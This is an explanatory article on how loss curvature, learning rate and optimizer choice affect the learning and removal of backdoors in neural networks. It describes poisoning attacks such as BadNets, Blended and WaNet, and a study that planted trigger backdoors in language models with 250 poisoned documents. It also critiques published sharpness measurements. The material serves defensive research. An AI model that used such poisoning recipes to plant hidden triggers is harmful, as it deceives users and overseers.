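# How loss sharpness, learning rate and optimizer choice affect the learning and removal of backdoors in neural networks

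## Backdoors, loss curvature and training steps

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor may label ordinary pictures as well as any other classifier, but label any picture with a small white square in the corner "aeroplane". The first papers on such attacks date from 2017. The attacks are a concern because few people build their networks entirely by themselves. Most train on data from the web, rent a cloud service to do the training, or download finished weights from strangers. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

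The obvious way to try to remove a backdoor from a suspect network is to train it a little longer on clean examples. This is called vanilla fine-tuning, and it works inconsistently. The result depends largely on the size of each training step, the rule that turns the error signal into a step (the optimizer), and how steeply the error rises around the network's current weights. These factors also affect whether the network learns the backdoor in the first place.

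### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A classifier stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that turn an input into an answer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the answers match the labels on a set of examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can train the network to do something else as well. Later attacks vary the method described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which the attacker adds the trigger to a share of the training images and relabels them as desired, and the network is then trained as usual.

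Take CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. At a rate of 10% the attacker picks 5,000 photographs, paints a white 3 × 3 square into the same corner of each, and labels them all "aeroplane". The square covers nine of 1,024 pixels. In most of those pictures it is the only reliable clue to the label, so the easiest way for training to reduce the error on them is to let the square override everything else in the image. (Some papers, Dunnett and colleagues among them, divide the poisoned images by the clean ones, which turns 5,000 against 45,000 into 11.1%. At low rates the difference is trifling.)

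Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as one of the triggers. On clean digits, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. On triggered digits, they missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A traffic-sign detector trained on stop signs with a yellow square classified about 90% of such signs as speed limits. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a Post-it note on it. In some of the digit runs, they had to change the step size and the batch size before training on the poisoned data converged.

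Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the sign detector that fired only when the sticker was present. These are trigger neurons, meaning neurons whose activation changes much more than others' when the trigger is added to an image. A neuron's trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference in its activation between images with the trigger and the same images without it.

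Three image attacks recur throughout the research on removal:

- **BadNets** pastes a small fixed patch over the same spot in every poisoned image.
- **Blended** mixes a whole second picture faintly into the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compute each pixel as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the photograph, k the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) and α the strength of the mix.
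- **WaNet** bends the image slightly along a smooth, fixed warping field and adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, also show the network randomly bent images with correct labels, so that only the one chosen warp works as a trigger.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, classes the BadNets trigger as visible and the Blended and WaNet triggers as invisible. That label is generous for Blended. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to pick out the altered images, they missed 38.6% of the warped ones (WaNet), 8.7% of the patched ones (BadNets) and only 1.4% of the blended ones. However, the visibility of a blended trigger depends heavily on the blending ratio α.

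For the study of training settings, a more important difference is what the attacker must control. BadNets and Blended require access only to the data, and the victim then chooses the learning rate and optimizer. WaNet assumes that the attacker runs the training and so chooses both.

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so an attacker poisons them by adding documents rather than falsifying labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens (word fragments). In a sample document published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, the trigger is the word SUDO in angle brackets. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from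 scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so a very low poisoning rate does not by itself rule out a backdoor.

### Reading attack success rate and clean accuracy together

The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored classifier is the share of triggered test inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Chen and colleagues explain that the attacker needs both to be high, because a drop in normal performance would reveal the backdoor. A defender wants to remove the backdoor, which means lowering the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Many papers call this "purification".

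The same measures apply to text with small changes. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switch language, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. They also tested phrases that resemble the trigger, to see how precisely the model had learned it.

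Either number can mislead alone. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, backdoored networks of one common type (PreAct-ResNet18) on CIFAR-10 and then tried several removal methods, giving the defender 5% of the clean training data. Four of their results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, before any removal | 91.82% | 93.79% |
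| BadNets, after vanilla fine-tuning | 90.29% | 1.70% |
| BadNets, after Neural Cleanse | 57.22% | 0.90% |
| Blended, after vanilla fine-tuning | 92.48% | 82.22% |

The Blended network in the last row has the highest accuracy of the four on ordinary pictures, but the trigger still works on it four times out of five. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the network to resist it, gives the lowest ASR, but here it also lowered the network's accuracy by 35 points. A low ASR alone doesn't show that a network has been repaired, since a ten-class network that guesses at random has an ASR of about 10%.

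### Gradient steps and the Hessian

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples, and training tries to lower it. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and so points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One step of gradient descent moves the weights w the opposite way:

w ← w − ηg

The factor η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the procedure stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Other optimizers, such as Adam, rescale the gradient before applying it. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from weights that have already been trained.

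The number of training steps may matter separately from the number of examples. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the language-switching backdoor. They suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they leave the question open.

The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so how the loss changes nearby depends on curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along its direction. Moving away from the minimum in either direction along an eigenvector raises the loss steeply if the eigenvalue is large and only slightly if it is small. A sharp minimum has high curvature, and a flat minimum has low curvature. A loss basin is the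 low-loss region around a minimum, separated from other such regions by higher loss.

Because there are millions of eigenvalues, researchers usually report only the largest one or the trace, which is the sum of them all. If the weights move a short distance r away from a minimum, the loss rises by at most ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue. If the direction is random, the average rise is ½r² times the trace divided by the number of weights. The two measures can disagree about which minimum is sharper. A minimum with curvatures of 20 and 1 has a larger top eigenvalue than one with curvatures of 12 and 12 (20 versus 12), but a smaller trace (21 versus 24).

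Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use "sharpness" only for the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, report both the largest eigenvalue and the trace, and argue from them that backdoored networks end up in sharper minima than clean ones. Both measures also depend on which examples are used to compute the loss, so the same weights can be at a flat minimum of the loss on clean images and at a sharp minimum of the loss on triggered ones.

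### When a minimum holds the weights

The link between sharpness and learning rate shows up already with a single weight. Let the loss be ½λw², a parabola with its minimum at w = 0 and curvature λ. The slope at w is λw, so one step leads to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Every step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. If this factor is between −1 and 1, the weight shrinks towards the minimum. If it is below −1, the weight jumps across the valley and lands further out each time. The weight therefore converges to the minimum only if η is below 2/λ. That limit is 0.04 for a sharp valley with λ = 50 and 1 for a flat one with λ = 2.

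| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp valley, λ = 50 | factor 0.5, stable | factor −1.5, the weight leaves |
| Flat valley, λ = 2 | factor 0.98, stable | factor 0.9, stable |

At η = 0.05, a weight that starts 0.001 from the bottom of the sharp valley is 0.06 away after ten steps and more than 3 away after twenty. At η = 0.01, it never leaves the valley.

With more weights, this rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a loss with curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, 2/η is about 22, so the weights converge in both directions. At η = 0.11, 2/η is about 18, so they diverge along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one. A well-chosen learning rate could therefore destroy a backdoor and spare ordinary recognition if the backdoor depended on steep directions and recognition on shallow ones, but whether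 real networks have such a neat separation is an empirical question.

Real loss surfaces are also not parabolas. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered there. The weights began to oscillate, as the parabola predicts, but they did not diverge. The loss fluctuated from step to step but still fell in the long run. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces it in a simple function and explains why the sharpness there ends just below 2/η.

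The learning rate thus caps sharpness. In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 midway, and sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new cap. In another, they approximated training with infinitely small steps, which impose no cap, and the sharpness of an image network on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Two clean networks may therefore differ in sharpness simply because they were trained with different learning rates.

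The limit also depends on the optimizer. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, and the classic (Polyak) version with strength β raises the threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η. At the common setting β = 0.9 that is 3.8/η, so a learning rate of 0.05 no longer makes the weight diverge in the valley with λ = 50. Nesterov momentum at the same β lowers the threshold to about 1.36/η, so the weight does diverge at that learning rate. SGD has no such simple formula. Its sharpness does not level off at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. Few people train on the full dataset at every step, so 2/λ is best treated as a guide to the direction of an effect.

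### Sharpness-aware minimization

A large learning rate avoids sharp minima as a side effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that seeks flat minima deliberately, to improve accuracy on unseen data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood, out to a distance ρ, has a low loss. Finding the worst point in that neighbourhood exactly would take too long, so each SAM step uses an approximation with two moves.

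1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w and rescale it to length ρ, which gives the perturbation ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at w + ε, where the loss is higher, and apply it to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε).

Suppose g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, the default that Foret and colleagues recommend. The length of g is 5, so ε = (0.03, 0.04). SAM computes the gradient at the worsened point, then uses it to update the original weights.

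The parabola illustrates the effect of the detour. From w = 0.1, with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, an ordinary step in the sharp valley (λ = 50) leads to 0.05 and a SAM step to 0.025. In the flat valley (λ = 2), the two steps lead to 0.098 and 0.097. The extra push is ηλρ, so it grows with the curvature. Close to the bottom, it carries the weight past the minimum at every step, and the weight ends up alternating between roughly 0.017 and −0.017 in the sharp valley and between 0.0005 and −0.0005 in the flat one. In a network with many directions to move in, this oscillation is one way to understand why SAM drifts towards flatter regions.

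SAM computes two gradients per step, while ordinary training computes one. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many epochs (passes through the data). SAM still did better, cutting the test error from 2.2% to 1.6% in the best setting for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

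## Whether backdoored models sit in sharper minima, and what trigger neurons have to do with it

Several backdoor defences assume that planting a backdoor leaves a network in a sharp minimum, so moving the network to a flatter one should remove the backdoor. The idea goes back to *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), which proposed it as a conjecture, on the grounds that a backdoored network has to learn both clean and poisoned data, while a benign network (one trained on clean data alone) learns only clean data. In 2024, Karim and colleagues, largely the same team, repeated the claim as an observation and added a theorem in support. Their measurements show a large difference between the two kinds of network, but it is much less clear what the difference means, partly because the two papers describe the measurement differently.

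### Curvature of benign and backdoored networks

Karim and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum 0.9 and a starting learning rate of 0.01. They poisoned 10% of the images, except in two attacks that add a trigger without changing any labels, where they poisoned 80% (presumably of one class). They computed the Hessian on a single batch of 200 images. Every attack in the table below had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%. The eigenvalue for the benign network comes from a 2023 paper by Karim and colleagues.

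| Network | Trigger | Largest eigenvalue | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | none | 20.1 | 95.21% |
| SIG | faint stripes, labels unchanged | 514.1 | 88.64% |
| LIRA | learned, made to be imperceptible | 562.8 | 92.15% |
| Dynamic | different for each image | 564.2 | 92.52% |
| BadNets | small patch | 573.8 | 92.96% |
| Trojan | fixed pattern | 616.3 | 89.57% |
| ISSBA | faint, different for each image | 684.4 | 92.80% |
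| Blended | second picture mixed in | 715.5 | 94.11% |
| CLB | added pattern, labels unchanged | 717.6 | 92.78% |

The backdoored networks' largest Hessian eigenvalues are 26 to 36 times the benign network's. For BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Dynamic, the trace of the Hessian runs from 6,626 to 8,046, only 11 to 13 times the largest eigenvalue in each case. These networks have about 11 million weights, but unless large negative eigenvalues offset positive ones in the trace, at most about 130 directions can have even a tenth of the largest curvature, and the loss is close to flat in nearly all the others.

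The difference in sharpness between backdoored and benign networks appears late in training. Karim and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, for four attacks and found that the networks differed little at the start. Clean accuracy and ASR both rose at around epoch 80, and the difference from the benign network was clear after epoch 100.

Epoch 100 is also when their schedule divides the learning rate by ten. Cohen and colleagues' formula for gradient descent with momentum caps sharpness at about 380 for a learning rate of 0.01 and about 3,800 for 0.001. All eight backdoored values lie between these caps, as one would expect if the networks could sharpen fully only after the learning rate dropped. The comparison is approximate because the formula applies to training on the full dataset and to the loss that training minimises, while the table uses a different loss,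 as explained below. The lower learning rate also can't explain the whole gap between the backdoored and benign networks, since the benign network was presumably trained on the same schedule and its sharpness stayed near 20.

Karim and colleagues also plotted spectra for five other architectures under BadNets, and for five attacks on a ResNet34 trained on 12 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They used only 12 classes because the Hessian for all 1,000 did not fit into 96 GB of memory. The ImageNet plots compare backdoored networks before and after backdoor removal, so they don't show whether a benign network would have been flatter.

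The figures for networks after removal are less reliable than those in the table. In 2023, Karim and colleagues reported a largest eigenvalue of 2.79, a trace of 16.94 and an ASR of 1.86% for the BadNets network after applying a method that changes only the last layer. A 2024 table lists the same three numbers for a different method that adjusts every layer. The figures match for all four attacks that both tables cover.

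Sixteen of the 2023 figures, for plain fine-tuning of the whole network, also have the same two decimals as the 2024 figures for an unrelated pruning method, although 14 of the 16 differ before the decimal point (4.42 and 8.42, or 25.36 and 45.36). Separate experiments would not produce this match by chance. The figures for backdoored networks before removal also agree between the papers, but the reuse of the same networks is enough to explain that. Until somebody repeats the measurements, it is best not to rely on the reported flatness of networks after backdoor removal.

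Another experiment bears on whether a backdoor needs a sharp minimum. Karim and colleagues let the attacker add a penalty on sharpness while training a BadNets network. As they raised the weight of the penalty from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the ASR fell from 100% to 95.87%, 87.74% and 76.04%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 91.68%. Penalizing sharpness therefore made the backdoor harder to learn, but even with the largest penalty it worked on about three images out of four, which is still serious. The results list only ASR and accuracy, so it is hard to tell how flat these networks became.

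### Which loss the Hessian describes

Sharpness depends on which examples go into the loss, so interpreting the table requires knowing what was in that batch of 200 images. In 2023, Karim and colleagues wrote that they computed the loss on the clean training set because they were interested in performance on clean data. In their 2024 paper, they again refer to sharpness with respect to clean data in the introduction, and to "training samples" in the methods. But the exact definition in the appendix includes both clean images with their labels and triggered images with their original, true labels.

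The eigenvalues are identical to the last digit for the attacks that appear in both papers. The papers seem to describe the same measurements differently, and it is unclear which description is right. Neither description includes the attacker's labels, so the table does not show the curvature of the loss that the poisoned training minimised.

If the batch was clean, the result is strong, because it means the backdoor affects the curvature of the clean loss even though the network classifies clean images almost normally. A defender with a few hundred clean images could in principle measure this effect, and the curvature might help fine-tuning on clean data remove the backdoor.

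If the appendix is right instead, about 20 of the 200 images carry the trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%, and a backdoored network misclassifies nearly all of them, as the attacker intended. The loss on those images is high and its gradient is far from zero, so the weights are not at a minimum of this loss, sharp or flat. The 20 badly misclassified images might account for an eigenvalue of several hundred. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure this eigenvalue.

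Karim and colleagues defend using true labels by arguing that the anomaly in a backdoored network comes from pairing a trigger with a wrong label. Training on triggered images with unchanged labels, they say, would simply produce a robust clean network. Two of their own attacks, SIG and CLB, contradict this, since both leave the labels unchanged and reach an ASR of 100%. Their rows are also the most informative in the table, because the true label and the training label coincide. The network has therefore presumably fitted the triggered images in the batch even under the appendix's definition, yet the largest eigenvalues are 514.1 and 717.6. This is some evidence, from two networks and one batch each, that wrong answers on triggered images don't fully explain the sharpness.

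### Theorem 1 of Karim and colleagues

In 2023 Karim and colleagues left the mathematics of the connection to future work. The theorem of 2024 is meant to fill the gap. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast something can change. The gradient of the loss ℓ on an example x is L-Lipschitz if, for any two settings θ₁ and θ₂ of the weights,

‖∇ℓ(x, θ₁) − ∇ℓ(x, θ₂)‖ ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

Moving the weights by a distance of 0.1 can then change the gradient by at most 0.1L. Since curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, no eigenvalue of the Hessian can exceed L. According to the theorem, the constant for clean examples, L_c, is smaller than the constant for poisoned ones, L_b, and the overall loss of the backdoored network has the constant L_b.

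The proof starts with a step that nobody would dispute. An example is either clean or poisoned, so the change in its gradient is at most the larger of the two possible changes. Everything then hangs on showing that the poisoned change is the larger, and here Karim and colleagues argue in words:

1. The network has memorised the trigger, and a small group of its weights is far more sensitive to the trigger than the rest.
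2. A small shift of the weights therefore breaks the trigger's hold but barely affects ordinary recognition.
3. Before the shift, triggered images with their true labels produce a large gradient, because the network gets them wrong. After the shift it gets them right, and the gradient is small.
4. The gradient on triggered images has thus changed a lot over a short distance, while the gradient on clean images has hardly changed.

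Step 1 is an assumption taken from earlier empirical papers on defences. It already contains the conclusion, because a backdoor that disappears after any small shift of the weights is a sharp one. It also fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If a small shift in the right group of weights were so easy to achieve, vanilla fine-tuning would not have left their Blended backdoor with an ASR of 82.22%.

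Even if step 1 is correct, the argument has two other weaknesses. First, it compares gradient changes between only one pair of weight settings, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold for all pairs. Second, two networks of the same type have the same loss function for a given image, whatever their weights. A constant that covers the whole weight space therefore cannot distinguish a backdoored network from a benign one, though it may distinguish one set of images from another.

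Finally, L_b is an upper bound on curvature. A network with a bound of 700 can have an actual curvature of 5, so the network with the higher bound can easily lie in the flatter region. The theorem therefore adds no support to the empirical claim, which still rests on the measurements.

### Trigger neurons and their weights

The assumption in step 1 does have a literature behind it, which looks at individual neurons rather than at the loss surface as a whole. To find the neurons that matter, researchers rank them by trigger-activated change. For neuron k,

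TAC_k = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖h_k(xᵢ ⊕ δ) − h_k(xᵢ)‖

Here h_k(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, xᵢ ⊕ δ is the i-th image with the trigger added, and N is the number of images. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" usually means a whole channel, whose activation is a grid of numbers. The bars then stand for the length of the difference between two grids.

Suppose two neurons, each with a single output, are tested on three images. The first neuron gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0 on the clean images and 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 with the trigger. The differences are 2.0, 1.7 and 2.0, so its TAC is 1.9. The second gives 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on the clean images and 1.1, 0.3 and 0.7 with the trigger, so its TAC is about 0.07. The first is a trigger neuron and the second is not, although the second is more active on clean images. Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it is a tool for researchers who planted the backdoor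 themselves.

Zhu and colleagues plotted TAC against the norm (length) of each neuron's weight vector for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The two are highly correlated, so trigger neurons tend to have large weights. They interpret this to mean that a neuron with large weights can make the trigger override the ordinary features of the image. Based on this finding, they built a version of sharpness-aware minimization that perturbs large weights more.

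Part of the correlation may be mechanical, however. A neuron's response to a change in its input is proportional to its weights, so doubling the weights doubles its reaction to the trigger and to every other pattern, unless a later layer normalises the result. A neuron with large weights would also have a high "TAC" for a harmless sticker that was absent from the training data. The useful control is the same plot for such a pattern, or for a benign network. If the correlation there is just as strong, large weights are a sign of a responsive neuron and only weak evidence of a backdoor.

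Evidence also comes from deliberately perturbing neurons. Adversarial neuron pruning, a defence from 2021, uses clean data to find the changes to neurons' weights that raise the loss most, then masks the neurons most sensitive to those changes. According to Zhu and colleagues, the method is based on the premise that backdoor-related neurons are more sensitive to such changes than other neurons.

The search uses only clean images, so if it finds trigger neurons, changing those neurons must raise the clean loss. The clean loss therefore cannot be entirely flat in their directions. The search often seems to find them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests at a 10% poisoning rate, pruning reduced the ASR to 3.83% for BadNets and 1.54% for WaNet, but left it at 57.38% for Blended, 84.82% for Trojan and 97.24% for SIG. They suspect the best pruning threshold varies by attack. It is also possible that some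 backdoors are stored in neurons that aren't especially sensitive on clean data.

### Gradients on clean data

How far fine-tuning moves a neuron's weights depends on their gradient. Two papers have measured this gradient for individual neurons, and their results appear at first to disagree.

Zhu and colleagues took a network with a Blended backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean images. On the first batch of 256, they recorded the gradient norm for each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. All the norms were very small, with no significant difference between neurons with high and low TAC. Because the whole layer received almost no gradient, this result doesn't show that trigger neurons in particular are cut off from the clean gradient. Zhu and colleagues attribute the small gradients to the network already fitting the clean images, which leaves little error to correct. After 100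 epochs of fine-tuning, most of the weight norms in that layer had barely changed.

In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (NeurIPS 2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues found larger gradients in backdoored networks than in a clean one. They used the same layer of the same type of network, with four attacks (BadNets, Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet) at a 10% poisoning rate. But they averaged each neuron's gradient norm over an epoch of "clean unlearning", training that deliberately raises the loss on clean images.

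The two results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues compare neurons inside one backdoored network, while Lin and colleagues compare backdoored networks with a clean one. The moment of measurement differs too. Reversing the direction of training does not alter the length of the gradient at a given point, so on the very first batch both procedures would give the same norms. After that, unlearning carries the weights away from the region where the clean loss is low. If the weights move by a small displacement d, the gradient becomes roughly

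g + Hd

where g is the gradient at the start and H the Hessian. With g close to zero, what builds up is the curvature term. A larger average gradient during unlearning is therefore what one would expect if the clean loss of a backdoored network really is sharper, and it gives the claim of Karim and colleagues some indirect support from a different laboratory.

The support is limited, because an epoch of unlearning goes far beyond the neighbourhood in which that approximation holds. Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. The gradient for a weight is the incoming activation multiplied by the backpropagated error, so larger activations produce larger gradients even if nothing else differs. Lin and colleagues found much larger activations in the backdoored network, with a maximum of 1.71 in the last convolutional layer, against 0.57 in the clean one.

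Lin and colleagues also compared two ways of unlearning each backdoored network: raising the loss on clean images, and raising it on triggered images with the attacker's label. For each neuron, they added up the absolute changes in its weights. The neurons that changed most in the first procedure also tended to change most in the second. During clean unlearning, the neurons' responses to triggered images rose, while their responses to clean images changed only slightly. Training on clean data can therefore change the neurons that carry the backdoor, at least when it raises the loss.

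### A toy model with one trigger weight

A model with two weights makes it easier to see how all this fits together. It is an illustration only, and no real network is so tidy. Let the network's output (the logit) be

z = a·x + b·t

where x is an ordinary feature of the image and t is the strength of the trigger. A positive z means "aeroplane" and a negative one "cat". For cats x = −1 and for aeroplanes x = +1. The trigger gives t = 10, and clean images have t = 0. The loss is the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), with y = +1 for aeroplanes and −1 for cats.

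With a = 4 and b = 0.6, a clean cat image gets z = −4, and the network classifies it correctly. A cat image with the trigger gets z = −4 + 6 = 2, so the backdoor works and the network classifies the image as an aeroplane.

The slope of the loss along b is proportional to t, and the curvature to t². For a clean image both are zero, as is the mixed second derivative in a and b. The clean loss is therefore flat along b and stays the same whether b is 0.6, 60 or −60. The poisoned loss is sharp along b. For the triggered cat with the attacker's label, its curvature is t²·σ(z)·σ(−z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 100 × 0.881 × 0.119, or 10.5. Lowering b by only 0.2 destroys the backdoor.

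Gradient steps on clean images cannot change b here at any learning rate, because the gradient for b is zero. SAM also leaves b unchanged, since its perturbation follows the same gradient. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, but only slowly. Ordinary training raises a, which outweighs the trigger once it exceeds 6, but this takes about 35,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would lower b by 0.5% in 1,000 steps at the same learning rate and a common decay setting of 0.0005.

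Now let the trigger neuron respond weakly to clean cats, say with t = 0.5, perhaps because some of them have a bright corner.

| Example | t | Slope along b | Curvature along b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered cat, attacker's label | 10 | −1.19 | 10.5 |
| Clean cat, no response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean cat, weak response | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The slope for the clean cat is now positive, so fine-tuning lowers b. If every clean cat responded this way and a stayed fixed, b would fall below the critical value of 0.4 after about 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or 170 steps at 0.1. Training on clean data can therefore weaken the backdoor, but the gradient is very small, so whether it weakens it enough in a realistic number of steps depends on the learning rate.

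Fine-tuning shrinks b only if the trigger neuron responds to clean images from classes other than the attacker's target. If the neuron responds instead to clean aeroplanes, the target class, the slope has the opposite sign and fine-tuning makes b larger, so clean images of the target class can strengthen a backdoor.

Real networks seem closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one. If the response on clean cats is weak but not zero, clean unlearning would raise b and therefore the network's response to the trigger, much as Lin and colleagues observed. If t were zero, unlearning would leave b unchanged and pruning guided by clean data could not find it, yet such pruning evidently finds something against BadNets and WaNet. The near-zero gradients that Zhu and colleagues measured are also consistent with a weak response, although the ordinary neurons in their network received equally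 small gradients.

The model also shows why the contents of Karim and colleagues' batch matter so much. If all 200 images were clean, an eigenvalue of several hundred could mean that a backdoor affects the clean loss much more than the 0.006 in the table suggests. The curvature could equally come from ordinary neurons, if the network fits its clean data less well because it also had to fit the poisoned data. To find out which, one could check whether the large entries of the corresponding eigenvector belong to neurons with high TAC.

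### Rescaled weights and the missing control

Sharpness is hard to compare between any two networks, backdoored or not, because many changes to the weights alter the Hessian without changing the network's behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, u and v, might have the loss ½(uv − 1)² on an input of 1. At u = v = 1 the loss is zero and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2. At u = 8 and v = ⅛ the product is still 1, so the network gives the same output for every input, but the largest eigenvalue is about 64. Common networks allow the same rescaling between layers because their standard activation function, the ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

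In this example, making one weight eight times larger and the other eight times smaller raises the sharpness 32-fold, which is about the size of the gap between benign and backdoored networks. The gap may still be real, because training both networks with the same recipe, including weight decay, should keep their scales broadly comparable. But Zhu and colleagues found that trigger neurons have unusually large weights, which is a specific reason to worry about scale here. Perturbing each weight in proportion to its size when measuring sharpness would largely avoid this problem and take little extra work.

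Sharpness is also a poor guide to a network's accuracy on new images, even though that accuracy was the original reason for the interest in flat minima. Among the eight backdoored networks in Karim and colleagues' table, the flattest (SIG) is the least accurate, and one of the two sharpest (Blended) is the most accurate. The correlation between the largest eigenvalue and clean accuracy is about +0.6, whereas it should be negative if flatter networks were better. Eight networks with eight different triggers can't establish a trend, but they do show that it isn't safe to describe sharp minima as "bad local minima", as Karim and colleagues do.

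The most important gap is the lack of a control network trained on ordinary mislabelled data. Karim and colleagues compare backdoored networks only with benign ones, as do Lin and colleagues when they measure gradients. In most of these attacks, the poisoned training set contains thousands of wrong labels, and any network that fits wrong labels has to bend its decision boundary around them. Sharpness could therefore result from fitting wrong labels in general, rather than from anything specific to backdoors.

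A fair test would be to train a network on each of four sets of 50,000 images, using the same training recipe. The first set is clean. In the second, 5,000 images carry a trigger and the label "aeroplane". In the third, 5,000 have the same wrong label but no trigger. In the fourth, 5,000 carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. One would then compute the Hessian of each network's loss separately on clean images, on triggered images labelled "aeroplane" and on triggered images with their correct labels.

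A network trained on the 5,000 mislabelled images without a trigger could well be sharper than the backdoored one, because it has to memorise the images one at a time. The trigger makes the wrong labels predictable, so the backdoored network can learn one simple rule for all of them. However, the SIG and CLB networks are sharp even though nobody changed their labels, which suggests that the trigger itself may increase sharpness.

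## The learning rate while a model trains on poisoned data

The learning rate affects whether a network learns a trigger. Over a fixed number of training steps, the network doesn't learn the trigger at a very low rate and learns the backdoor at a moderate rate, while a very high rate damages the whole model. Between the low and moderate rates, there is often a range where the network learns its ordinary task but only part of the backdoor.

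The single-weight parabola explains most of this. After k steps at learning rate η, a weight in a valley of curvature λ has covered a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of its distance to the minimum. Suppose the training loss has curvature 5 along a direction that encodes the ordinary task, and 0.5 along one that encodes the trigger, because few examples carry the trigger. After 100 steps, the weights have come this far:

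| Learning rate | Ordinary task | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | diverges | 100% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the network has nearly finished learning the ordinary task but has learned less than half of the backdoor. A rate of 0.5 exceeds the stability limit 2/λ in the steeper direction, where λ is the curvature in that direction, so training on the ordinary task diverges.

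In this model, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 cover 39% of the distance to the trigger, almost the same as 100 steps at 0.01. Well below the stability limit, the distance covered depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. This is only roughly true of real training.

### Moderate-fitting

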